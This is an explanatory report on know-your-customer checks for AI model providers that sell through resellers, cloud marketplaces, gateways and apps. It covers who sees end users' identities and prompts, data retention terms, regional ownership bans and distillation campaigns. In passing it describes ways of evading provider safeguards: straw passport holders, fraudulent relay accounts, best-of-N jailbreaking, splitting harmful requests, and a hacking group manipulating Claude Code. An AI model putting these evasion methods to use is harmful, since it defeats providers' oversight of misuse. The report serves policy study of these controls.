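# Know-your-customer duties for AI model providers that sell through resellers, cloud marketplaces and fine-tuning services

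## What does it mean for an AI provider to know its customer?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to AI models over the internet. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where banks establish who a customer is, judge the risk the customer poses and monitor what the customer does. Researchers and policymakers have proposed similar checks for AI, and some AI companies have begun to run them. The banking practice does not fit AI exactly, because many users reach the models through other firms.

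An employee of an insurance firm might paste a contract into an app that writes summaries. The app's developer buys model access from a reseller, which has an account with Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets Amazon's cloud customers use models made by other companies. Bedrock sends the text to Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic is the model provider, and the employee is the end user, meaning the person or organisation whose request the model finally answers. Which of the others in this chain, including the employee, is Anthropic's customer?

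The contracts define the customer narrowly. Anthropic's terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, treat the "Customer" as the party that accepts them, and allow that party to build products for "its own customers and end users". Here that party is presumably the reseller. The app developer is then the reseller's customer, the insurance firm is the developer's customer, and the employee may have no contract except with an employer. Anthropic could check the reseller thoroughly and confirm that it is a real software dealer that pays its bills without learning anything about the person who pasted in the contract.

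### The companies in between

An intermediary is any party between the model provider and the end user, such as the app developer in the example. Authorised resellers are also intermediaries, selling access under a contract with the provider or a cloud platform. *How to Choose an AI API Reseller?*, a guide by the Taiwanese vendor CloudInsight, gives ordinary reasons for buying through a reseller, including payment in local currency, invoices in the official format and support in Chinese.

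A cloud marketplace, such as Bedrock, offers other companies' models to people who already have an account with the cloud company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists the Chinese companies Ant Group and Tencent among the significant buyers of AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

A gateway forwards requests to several models through one interface and one set of credentials. Some companies run their own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a financial-services company. Staff sign in with an internal credential, and the gateway fetches the model vendor's credential, records who used it and never gives it to them. Other gateways are businesses open to the public. According to LLM Gateway's *Legal information*, its counterparty at each of its 45 AI providers is the entity named in the terms that apply to LLM Gateway's own account.

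An unauthorised relay resells model access without the provider's permission, often to places where the provider does not offer the model. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a relay called Poison Claude, which takes payment in cryptocurrency, issues buyers a key and has them point their coding software at its servers. Okta thinks the relay probably got its access by registering Amazon accounts fraudulently.

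Last, a fine-tuning service trains an existing model further on a customer's data and hosts the result. Microsoft, for instance, lets developers tune its MAI models through outside platforms such as Fireworks and Baseten. One company can play several of these roles at once. Microsoft is a model provider when it sells MAI and an intermediary when it sells another company's model through Azure.

### What a bank does

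The international standard for banks is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises it as requiring institutions to verify who their clients are, find the beneficial owners and understand the purpose of the business relationship. The American version comes from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), whose *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* adds continuous monitoring to these duties. This makes five duties in total, because identifying a customer and verifying the identity are separate steps.

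A bank identifies a customer by collecting a name, date of birth, address and government number, such as a passport number. It verifies the customer's identity by checking whether those details are true. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a bank can do this with an unexpired government document that carries a photograph, or without documents, by comparing the details with other sources or checking references with other financial institutions.

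When the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. The American rule counts anyone who holds 25% or more of the equity, directly or through other companies, and one person with significant responsibility for running the firm, such as the chief executive, even if that person owns no equity. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners.

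A person's indirect stake in a customer is the product of the ownership shares along each chain of companies, added up across the chains. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60% of A, and therefore 60% × 50% = 30% of the customer. Betty owns the other 40% of A and a third of B, which adds up to 20% + 16⅔% = 36⅔% of the customer. Carl and Diane each own a third of B, and therefore 16⅔% of the customer each. Allan's and Betty's indirect stakes are large enough to make them beneficial owners, but Carl's and Diane's are not.

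The bank must verify that Allan and Betty are real people with those names, but it need not investigate whether they own what the customer's representative says they own. It may take the representative's word unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. FinCEN forbids customers to name nominees or "straw men" as owners, but customers are responsible for complying with that rule.

The fourth job is to rate the risk. The bank finds out what the account is for and estimates what normal activity will look like, such as the number of deposits per month. The purpose of a safe deposit box is obvious, so the bank has nothing more to record. The fifth job is to monitor the account. The bank compares the customer's activity with what it expected, reports suspicious transactions and updates the file when something relevant changes. A corner shop that starts to wire large sums abroad no longer matches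 its expected activity, even if every document in its file is genuine.

Bank KYC mostly stops at the direct customer. Where that customer is itself a financial institution acting for clients, FinCEN does not categorically require the bank to collect information on "a customer's customer". The law firm WilmerHale (2016) likewise read the original rule as not requiring banks to identify an intermediary's underlying clients unless those clients already count as customers. It added that a bank may, under certain conditions, accept another financial institution's checks, an arrangement known as reliance. These allowances are tolerable in finance partly because the intermediary is usually a regulated institution with its own identity checks, which a company that makes a summarising app usually is not. If Anthropic applied the bank standard to the insurance employee's request, it would check the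 reseller and could stop there.

### Why a name is not enough

A provider can't always tell from a customer's identity and prompt whether a request is legitimate. Suppose someone passes the identity check with a genuine passport and asks a model to look for security flaws in a bank's login system. The request is routine if the bank has hired this person to test its defences, but otherwise it may be preparation for a break-in.

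Evidence about purpose separates the two, and it belongs to the risk-rating part of KYC. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders early access to powerful models, suggests what such evidence might be. Though it takes far more work than checking a passport, a developer could confirm an applicant organisation's legal status, assess its security practices and internal controls, and run background checks on the staff who would use the model.

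The name on an account can also belong to someone other than its user. In November 2026, Antipov reported in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that Chinese sellers were looking for real people to pass Claude's passport check on behalf of others. Such a straw account holder passes an identity check so that somebody else can use the account. The check works as designed, but the provider's record, though accurate, doesn't identify the user.

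### Three aims, and the checks they need

The oldest argument for KYC at AI companies concerns dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Tracing and deterring offenders both require a verified identity and a record that links it to the requests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a banned user would have to pass identity verification again before making another attempt. This holds only if the provider can recognise a returning user, and offenders can avoid recognition by using straw account holders, who register on their behalf.

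Preventing misuse takes more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that developers of models with dangerous capabilities ask users for government identification, check them against lists of known terrorists, and review their past queries. Users might also submit a statement of intended use, and the developer would then monitor whether their queries fit it. The paper also describes how, when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their payments to stay below the threshold, and legislators eventually made this a crime. It notes that an attacker can likewise split a harmful request into many queries that each look innocent. KYC for misuse therefore depends heavily on monitoring, which is hard for a provider that sees only some of the queries.

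Keeping out barred countries and companies is a different problem because the user's intent hardly matters. A company excluded by the provider's terms stays excluded even if it only wants to summarise invoices. The provider needs to know where the user is and who owns the company. Companies from regions where Anthropic does not offer its models had kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argues that governments such as China's can compel a parent company to share data or assist intelligence services, wherever the subsidiary is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that access depends on both location and ownership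 under an updated policy in force since 12 November 2026.

The bank test for beneficial owners fits this aim badly. A Singapore firm might belong entirely to a Chinese parent whose shares are spread among thousands of investors. No individual would reach the 25% threshold, so a bank that followed the American minimum would record one senior manager, who may well be a Singaporean living in Singapore. Anthropic's rule excludes the firm, but to apply it Anthropic needs to know the chain of parent companies and where they are headquartered, which a list of individuals may not include.

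The newest aim is to stop distillation campaigns, in which a rival collects a model's answers at scale and trains its own model on them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of April 2026 on the issue as evidence that the government recognises the threat. A provider cannot identify such a campaign from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of running these campaigns, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is ordinary on its own, but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

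Monitoring is the main defence against distillation, and it has to compare accounts with one another. Measuring each customer against their own baseline, as banks do, would miss a campaign in which no single account looks unusual. Identity checks also help, because they make new accounts harder to create and can reveal that seemingly unrelated accounts have the same owner. Anthropic therefore tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most.

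### Renting chips and using models

Much of the writing on KYC in AI is about customers who rent computing power, rather than those who buy access to models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check customers who rent large amounts of computing power, report the high-risk ones and refuse those the government names. The aim was to notice who might be training a powerful model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which customers above a set amount of computing power would prove their identity and document their projects. The Cloud Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect foreign adversaries of misusing rented chips (*US Cloud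 Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

None of this necessarily affects a person who only sends prompts to Claude, because that person trains no models and rents no chips. Egan and Heim acknowledged a related gap, that some less advanced models raise concerns about biological weapons without needing massive computing power. They also said that setting the threshold low enough to catch every model would mean collecting too much information to be useful.

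*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why the two kinds of check also differ in practice. Firms that rent chips for training are typically large and easy to identify, and they commit to long jobs. Requests to a finished model are small and extremely numerous, and software often generates them. Ansari adds that once a model is in use, its developer, the company that deploys it, the end user or someone who fine-tunes it can be the adversary. The same cloud company may run both businesses, but Amazon, for example, can check a customer who rents chips and still not know who is using Bedrock through a reseller's account.

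### Duties and house rules

Banks check their customers because the law requires it. FinCEN's rules define who counts as an owner, specify which details a bank must collect, and require it to keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. These rules are minimums, so a bank may also ask, for instance, about owners with stakes below 25%.

The identity check on Claude is Anthropic's own policy. *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Anthropic says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with legal obligations. It applies the check in "a few use cases" of its choosing, and could extend it to every account or drop it. A company's policy also binds other firms only through contracts. Anthropic can write identity checks into its terms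 with a reseller, but an app developer further down the chain takes on that duty only if the reseller passes it along.

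## Who can see the end user when a model is sold through others?

Several companies usually each hold part of the information about an end user, and which part each one holds depends on the sales channel. One may have the person's name, another the payment details and a third the prompts.

A request's source IP address also gives the provider a rough location, but normally only for the machine that connected directly to the provider's server. If an app's server in Virginia forwards a prompt from someone in Shenzhen, the model provider sees an address in Virginia.

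The table shows the usual arrangement in each channel. The "customer" is whoever holds the account. The vendors' documents contain little information about source addresses, so that column is based on whose server receives the request first.

| Channel | Customer's contract is with | Payment goes to | Identity data | Prompts | Source address | Can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |
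| Authorised reseller | Reseller | Reseller | Reseller | Whoever runs the model, and the reseller if requests pass through its servers | First company to receive the request | Reseller, cloud company or model provider |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, plus the model provider's terms | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Google, plus the model provider's terms | Google | Google | Google, and Anthropic for some Claude models | Google | Google |
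| Azure, OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Azure, Claude | Anthropic, through Microsoft's marketplace | Microsoft, which bills for Claude | Microsoft | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft or Anthropic |
| Gateway | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway and whoever runs the model | Gateway | Gateway; the provider can only cut off the whole gateway |
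| App built on the model | App developer | App developer | App developer | App developer and whoever runs the model | App developer | App developer; the provider can only cut off the whole app |

### Buying from the provider

A developer who uses the direct API opens an account with Anthropic, pays it and sends prompts to its servers. If the developer is also the end user, Anthropic has everything in the first row of the table. It may also have asked for a passport, in which case Persona, the outside verification company, holds the images and Anthropic views them through Persona's platform when needed.

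Anthropic sees much less once the developer builds something for other people. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and require them to help Anthropic verify their identity and use of the service. That clause does not mention the identities of the customer's own users. If one of those users breaks the rules, Anthropic can suspend the customer.

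A provider can review past use only through the data it stored. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, but it can approve customers to have their content left out of those logs. It also offers zero data retention, which means it stores no prompts or answers after it has replied. Software can still screen each request as it arrives, but nobody can later read what a suspicious account asked.

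Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention as a standing option on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models and requires data to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

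The policy met resistance when it took effect in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers evaluated the terms, which let Anthropic keep some content for up to two years. Anthropic has since temporarily allowed eligible organisations to use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications. This exception lasts until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

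### Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic delivers its models to Amazon Web Services (AWS), and AWS runs them. AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region, and the providers have no access to these accounts. When a Bedrock customer sends Claude a prompt, the prompt stays with AWS.

How long it stays depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model for which AWS stores nothing, whatever the customer's settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers OpenAI's models, apart from a few with openly published weights. For those, AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers flag for up to 30 days. (A classifier is software that sorts text by type, here into suspicious and ordinary.)

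The Fable models have stricter terms. Bedrock refuses requests unless the customer has switched on a setting that lets AWS review prompts and answers. AWS then stores all traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it with automated classifiers, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. Customers eligible for Anthropic's exception have zero retention until 31 December 2026.

Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access, but AWS carries it out and does not share the content with Anthropic. Before the Fable models, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, stored no prompts, and said it might give model providers anonymised statistics from its classifiers. Later, AWS required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the model provider. The setting that allowed this still exists, but AWS now calls it a legacy option and says that turning it on sends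 nothing to the provider.

If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the AWS account to ask what the customer is doing. It can suspend a customer who has broken the terms or does not answer. The address may belong to a reseller or an IT department, so the person who wrote the prompt may never hear of the enquiry.

### Google Cloud

Google sells Claude and other companies' models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, and customers send their requests to Google's endpoints. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy describes two levels of monitoring on the platform. The standard level has 90 days of storage, and a stricter level for designated models has 60. These models included Claude Mythos, Claude Fable, and Claude Opus 4.7 and later when used for work with both defensive and offensive applications. Ansari worked from documentation saved in May 2026, and Google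 has since shortened the 60 days to 30.

The 90-day figure applies to much less material than the 30-day one. Under the standard terms, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts if its classifiers find suspicious activity, and authorised employees can then read them. Customers who have signed a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt from this logging by default, and they probably include some of its larger customers.

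Google logs every prompt and response for the designated models, which it calls "Advanced AI". The current list has all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and four families of OpenAI models, including GPT Astra. Newer Opus and Sonnet models count only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for security work. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, customers instruct Google to store the prompts and responses outside their own accounts, where Google can analyse them automatically and its staff can read them if necessary. A project can get zero retention only if the model provider offers it and approves.

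Google has also added a level of terms for some of its own models, under which it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days but keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Google applied these terms to Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Google and AWS differ most in what they pass to Anthropic. A customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's platform. Google Cloud then sends the logged prompts and responses to Anthropic's safety staff in real time, in a form the customer cannot tamper with. Anthropic, however, says on its retention page that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google's cloud). Both statements could be true if Anthropic inspects the shared material without storing it, but neither company says this. Google's account is probably the better guide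 to what Anthropic receives because it is more specific, including the setting that turns on the sharing.

Even when Anthropic has the prompts, it may not know whose they are. Google's documentation describes sharing prompts and responses but does not mention the customer's identity records. At the time of Claude 3, Google sent Anthropic details from a request form so that Anthropic could approve access, according to a forum answer in *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*. The form asked for the applicant's Google account and project number, which would identify the account holder but not the people using what the account holder built.

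### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft has opposite arrangements for OpenAI's models and for Claude. It hosts OpenAI's models itself and says that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, so Microsoft does the monitoring. Its software looks for signs of recurring abuse and, when it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Other AI models review the sample, as do Microsoft employees if necessary.

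Each request carries the number of the customer's "resource", the container in Azure that holds the customer's settings and billing. Microsoft uses this number to keep each customer's flagged prompts separate. An investigator can use it to trace a prompt to a resource, but not to the individual user who wrote the prompt. Approved customers can have storage and human review of prompts turned off. Automated review may continue, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer or ask for human review to be turned back on.

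By contrast, Anthropic both sells and operates Claude on Azure, according to Microsoft documentation cited by Tech Wire Asia (2026), although the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure's machines, so Fable and Mythos prompts go to Anthropic's. Even when Azure hosts the model, Anthropic reviews the content that its safety systems flag and keeps classifier scores, billing data and unspecified "identifiers" on its own systems.

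Customers sign in through Azure, so Microsoft has the identity records while Anthropic has the prompts. The two companies could match these records because each reply carries one request number from Anthropic's systems and another from Azure's. Anthropic asks customers to quote both numbers when they need support. With Microsoft's help, Anthropic could probably trace a dangerous prompt to an Azure account and learn which company to ask about the end user.

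### Resellers, gateways and apps

What an authorised reseller can see depends on how it delivers access. Some resellers may sell a cloud account that the customer connects to directly, so the reseller sees the bill and the cloud company sees the requests. Others may pass requests through their own servers, so the reseller sees the prompts and source addresses, and every request appears to the cloud company to come from the reseller.

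Google's addendum requires resellers of the designated models to impose equivalent terms on their customers and give Google the right to enforce them. Resellers do not have to tell Google who those customers are.

Gateways add another account holder between the provider and the end user. A gateway can send a pass-through identifier with each request, a code that distinguishes end users without naming them. LLM Gateway's *AI provider information* shows that the gateway forwards such a code to only five of its 45 listed providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, and the versions of Claude on Azure and Google Cloud. Bedrock is not among them, so the company that receives Claude requests from this gateway can tell two users apart on Google Cloud but may be unable to on Bedrock.

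The gateway's list also gives Bedrock's retention period as zero days. That does not match AWS's terms for the Fable models, or for OpenAI traffic that AWS flags. A customer who trusted the list could send a confidential document believing that nobody would store it.

A company's internal gateway can identify its users much better. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers, who reach Claude and Gemini mostly through Google's platform. The gateway's usage records name the user or registered application behind each request. Before a prompt leaves the company, the gateway can also remove personal data or replace it with pseudonyms that PayPal can reverse. Google may therefore receive a prompt without the employee's name or the names in the original text.

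The same gateway handles more than 2,000 simultaneous voice calls for customer support. The usage records for such calls may list only the application, even though the caller is also an end user. PayPal presumably identifies callers in another system, but an investigator would have to connect the two sets of records.

In apps for the public, the developer may also know a user's email address and payment card, while the model provider knows the developer. This gap widens when the provider doesn't keep prompts. The software platform GitHub has a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic and is exempt from Google's prompt logging for abuse monitoring. Where those terms apply, only GitHub could later connect a user to a prompt, and only if it had kept the prompt.

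### An account with 40,000 people behind it

Suppose an insurer with 40,000 staff builds an internal chat tool on Claude. The head of IT opens one Bedrock account, and the tool uses one set of credentials for everybody. AWS can verify the insurer's registration, bank details and even the head of IT's passport, but every request will still come from the same account, whichever employee wrote it.

This makes monitoring much weaker. If each employee sends 25 prompts a day, the account's total is a million. An employee who starts sending 2,000 a day, to collect Claude's answers for a rival AI company, is sending 80 times the average, but the account's total traffic rises by only about 0.2%, too little to stand out from ordinary variation.

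It also makes enforcement clumsy. If AWS's classifiers flag a prompt about making a toxin, AWS writes to the head of IT, who has to find the author in the insurer's logs. If the chat tool does not record names, the author may be impossible to find. AWS could suspend the account, but this would cut off 39,999 other people.

The insurer could avoid some of these problems by giving each employee separate credentials. Ansari notes that AWS has tools for identifying who made a request and for keeping an audit log. Google also has audit logs, though customers must turn on the data access log separately. These tools help the cloud company only if the separate credentials reach it. If the chat tool signs in on everyone's behalf, the log will show the chat tool rather than the employee who made the request.

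Separate credentials still fall short of KYC, because the insurer creates them and the cloud company relies on the insurer to say who uses each one. Ansari likewise distinguishes "authenticated account identity", which all four vendors in the taxonomy offer, from full KYC. Ansari assesses authenticated account identity against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or deployer. It is irrelevant to six of them, and Ansari rates it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two.

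### What nobody knows, and what nobody passes on

Some facts about an end user may be missing from every company's records. If an app requires only an email address, no one in the chain has established the user's legal name. If a straw account holder passed the identity check, the records name the wrong person. The first server to receive a request also receives a source address, but that address can be misleading if the user has a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another place.

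A customer's ownership and purpose are also easy to miss. A reseller needs to know that a company pays its invoices, but has little commercial reason to ask who owns the company's parent. Anthropic needs that information to enforce its ban on companies with majority owners in unsupported regions. Similarly, nobody in the chain may have asked whether a person probing a bank's login page works for the bank.

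Other facts are in one company's records but are not shared with the others. The insurer may know which employee wrote a prompt, the app developer has its users' email addresses, and the reseller has its customers' names. Contracts often limit what these companies can disclose. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, treat a customer's prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information. Business customers want such promises because their prompts may contain medical files or details of unreleased products.

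Some vendors have begun to let platforms pass along a little more information about end users. Anthropic's *User Profiles* lets a platform register the people or companies it serves and tag each request with the matching profile, though Anthropic does not verify the details. Google made a similar end-user label generally available for its Gemini models in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*.

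The prompts can also end up divided between companies. Suppose a rival spreads a distillation campaign against Claude Fable 5 evenly over the direct API, Google Cloud and Bedrock. Anthropic receives the direct requests and, through Google's data sharing, the Google ones, so it can compare two-thirds of the campaign. AWS holds only the remaining third. Neither company can see the whole campaign unless they share information outside these terms.

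## How well do terms of service keep barred users out?

A provider that cannot see its end users can still bar some of them in its terms of service, make its customers responsible for the people they serve, and close accounts when it finds a breach. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which has disclosed several large failures of its rules.

### What the terms forbid

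Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends Claude a prompt, including people who reach it through cloud platforms, authorised resellers and other companies' apps. It forbids using Claude in violation of Anthropic's list of supported regions, or helping anyone else do so. It also forbids reselling access, relaying access or training an AI model on Claude's answers without permission. Banned users may not come back through a new account or somebody else's.

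Business customers also accept Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid them to train competing models with Claude or to help a third party do so. An insurer that used Claude's answers to train a small model for sorting its claims would not be competing with Anthropic, but it would still need permission under the Usage Policy.

Anthropic's terms set no deadline for customers to help it verify their identity and use of Claude, and don't list the documents it can ask for. They also don't generally require customers to check their own users in advance, though Anthropic may have separate agreements with approved resellers that do. A company with an app could therefore comply fully until Anthropic asked about a suspicious user, and then have only an email address to give it.

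Anthropic can suspend a customer over a breach, but it may struggle to recover much money. The terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, except when a third party brings a claim. Under the terms as written, a rival that spent $1 million on Claude's answers and trained a successful model on them would owe Anthropic at most $1 million in damages, although Anthropic could also ask a court to order the rival to stop. If the rival signed up under a false name, Anthropic may not know whom to sue and could then only close the account.

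### Who counts as barred

Anthropic's September 2025 rule targeted companies that used subsidiaries abroad to get around its regional ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An Anthropic executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

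Anthropic announced the current version of its usage policy in October 2026, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The regional rule, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), excludes any organisation that is headquartered or registered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or companies there. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), people who work for a company registered in an unsupported region may not use Claude even if they live elsewhere, so the ban covers an engineer in Lisbon who works remotely for a Moscow bank.

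The 50% ownership test that Anthropic announced in 2025 mentioned only corporate owners. The current wording counts individual owners too, so it also covers a Singapore firm whose majority owner is one investor living in Shanghai.

The word "control" matters when ownership runs through several firms, because a parent can control a firm without having a majority stake in it. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. The parent's indirect stake in the Singapore firm is 60% × 60% = 36%. But the parent has enough votes to control the Dubai company, which has enough votes to control the Singapore firm.

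Anthropic was probably spelling out an existing rule here. Its 2025 announcement already excluded firms whose ownership put them under the control of such jurisdictions, and Meduza found that the lists of supported countries from May and November 2026 were identical. But on 11 November, Russian Telegram channels and news outlets reported a new ban, so many of the people affected had apparently not known about the existing rule.

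Anthropic now also needs less evidence to act against a customer. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, the 2025 Usage Policy let Anthropic restrict customers "if we learn" that they had broken the rules, while the new version applies "if we suspect" that they may have. The new version also adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use. The lower standard suits a company that often has only indirect evidence, such as an odd pattern of traffic, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

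Some users may be barred by mistake because of their nationality. The rule depends on where people are and whom they work for, and a passport shows neither. EconoTimes reported that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with Chinese passports, while others said they could still use Claude. Meduza reported similar complaints from holders of Russian passports. These reports rely on what users said, and Anthropic may have had other evidence about where they were.

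### What OpenAI and Google do differently

OpenAI, like Anthropic, doesn't offer its products in China. But in July 2026 Anthropic said it was the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. If that is right, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could buy access to OpenAI's or Google's models from Singapore without breaking an ownership rule.

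OpenAI has concentrated on intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, services that let other people use its models directly, such as gateways, have needed its review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app doesn't need approval just because it uses a model for its own features, though OpenAI's other policies still apply. A contract summariser is clearly exempt, but a chat app that forwards whatever its users type is harder to classify, and gateway operators can avoid review if they pass their services off as apps.

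*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI reasons that its models have two layers of protection. The first is trained into the model, which refuses some harmful requests wherever it runs. The second is the systems and staff that monitor traffic and investigate abuse, and an intermediary can weaken it. Approved services must therefore keep safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate possible violations, and help enforce bans so that a user banned from one service cannot move to another.

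OpenAI also has a pass-through identifier called SafetyID. According to DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), SafetyID lets OpenAI act against a single user of a gateway instead of cutting off the whole gateway.

An anonymous code alone does not carry a user's ban from one service to another. If two gateways give the same person different codes, neither OpenAI nor the second gateway can recognise someone the first has banned unless they share other information, such as payment details or a verified identity. The codes also work only if the gateway is honest, because a dishonest operator could give one heavy user a thousand codes.

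Google relies partly on flow-down clauses, such as those in its addendum for resellers of the most capable models. These clauses require an intermediary to impose the provider's rules on its own customers. OpenAI's rule goes further because it allows OpenAI to refuse an intermediary before the first request arrives.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million answers from Claude. MiniMax collected more than 13 million, Moonshot more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek more than 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to grade answers, which helps to train another model.

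The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each (16 million ÷ 24,000). Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the others averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months, 670 exchanges would come to about seven a day. A programmer whose coding software calls Claude at every step can send seven in a few minutes.

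A limit on each account therefore does little. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, 24,000 accounts could still collect 2.4 million answers a day and finish the job in a week. To make the job take a year, Anthropic would have to limit each account to fewer than two exchanges a day, which would make Claude useless to its real customers. A distiller can also get around a lower limit by opening more accounts.

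Many of the accounts belonged to unauthorised relays. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

The laboratories gave false account details, but Anthropic caught them by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Data attached to the requests also led Anthropic to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

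Both the figures and the attribution come from Anthropic. In the same post, the company argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it already supported, so it had a reason to present them as serious. But it could count only the campaigns it had found. Free Press Journal, citing coverage of a letter to US senators, reported that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of another campaign, which used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and produced tens of millions of exchanges. That is about as many accounts as the three earlier laboratories used together.

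Barred users can do damage with much less traffic. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a case in which Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic identified the operation in September 2025, the same month it announced the stricter ownership rule. Its terms already prohibited both the hacking and the use of Claude from China.

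### Ordinary accounts for barred companies

Distillation campaigns relied on false accounts, but some companies gained access under real names. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese firms had used Claude despite the ban, according to a summary in Free Press Journal. Ant, the financial technology company, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through virtual private networks. Other firms gained access through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

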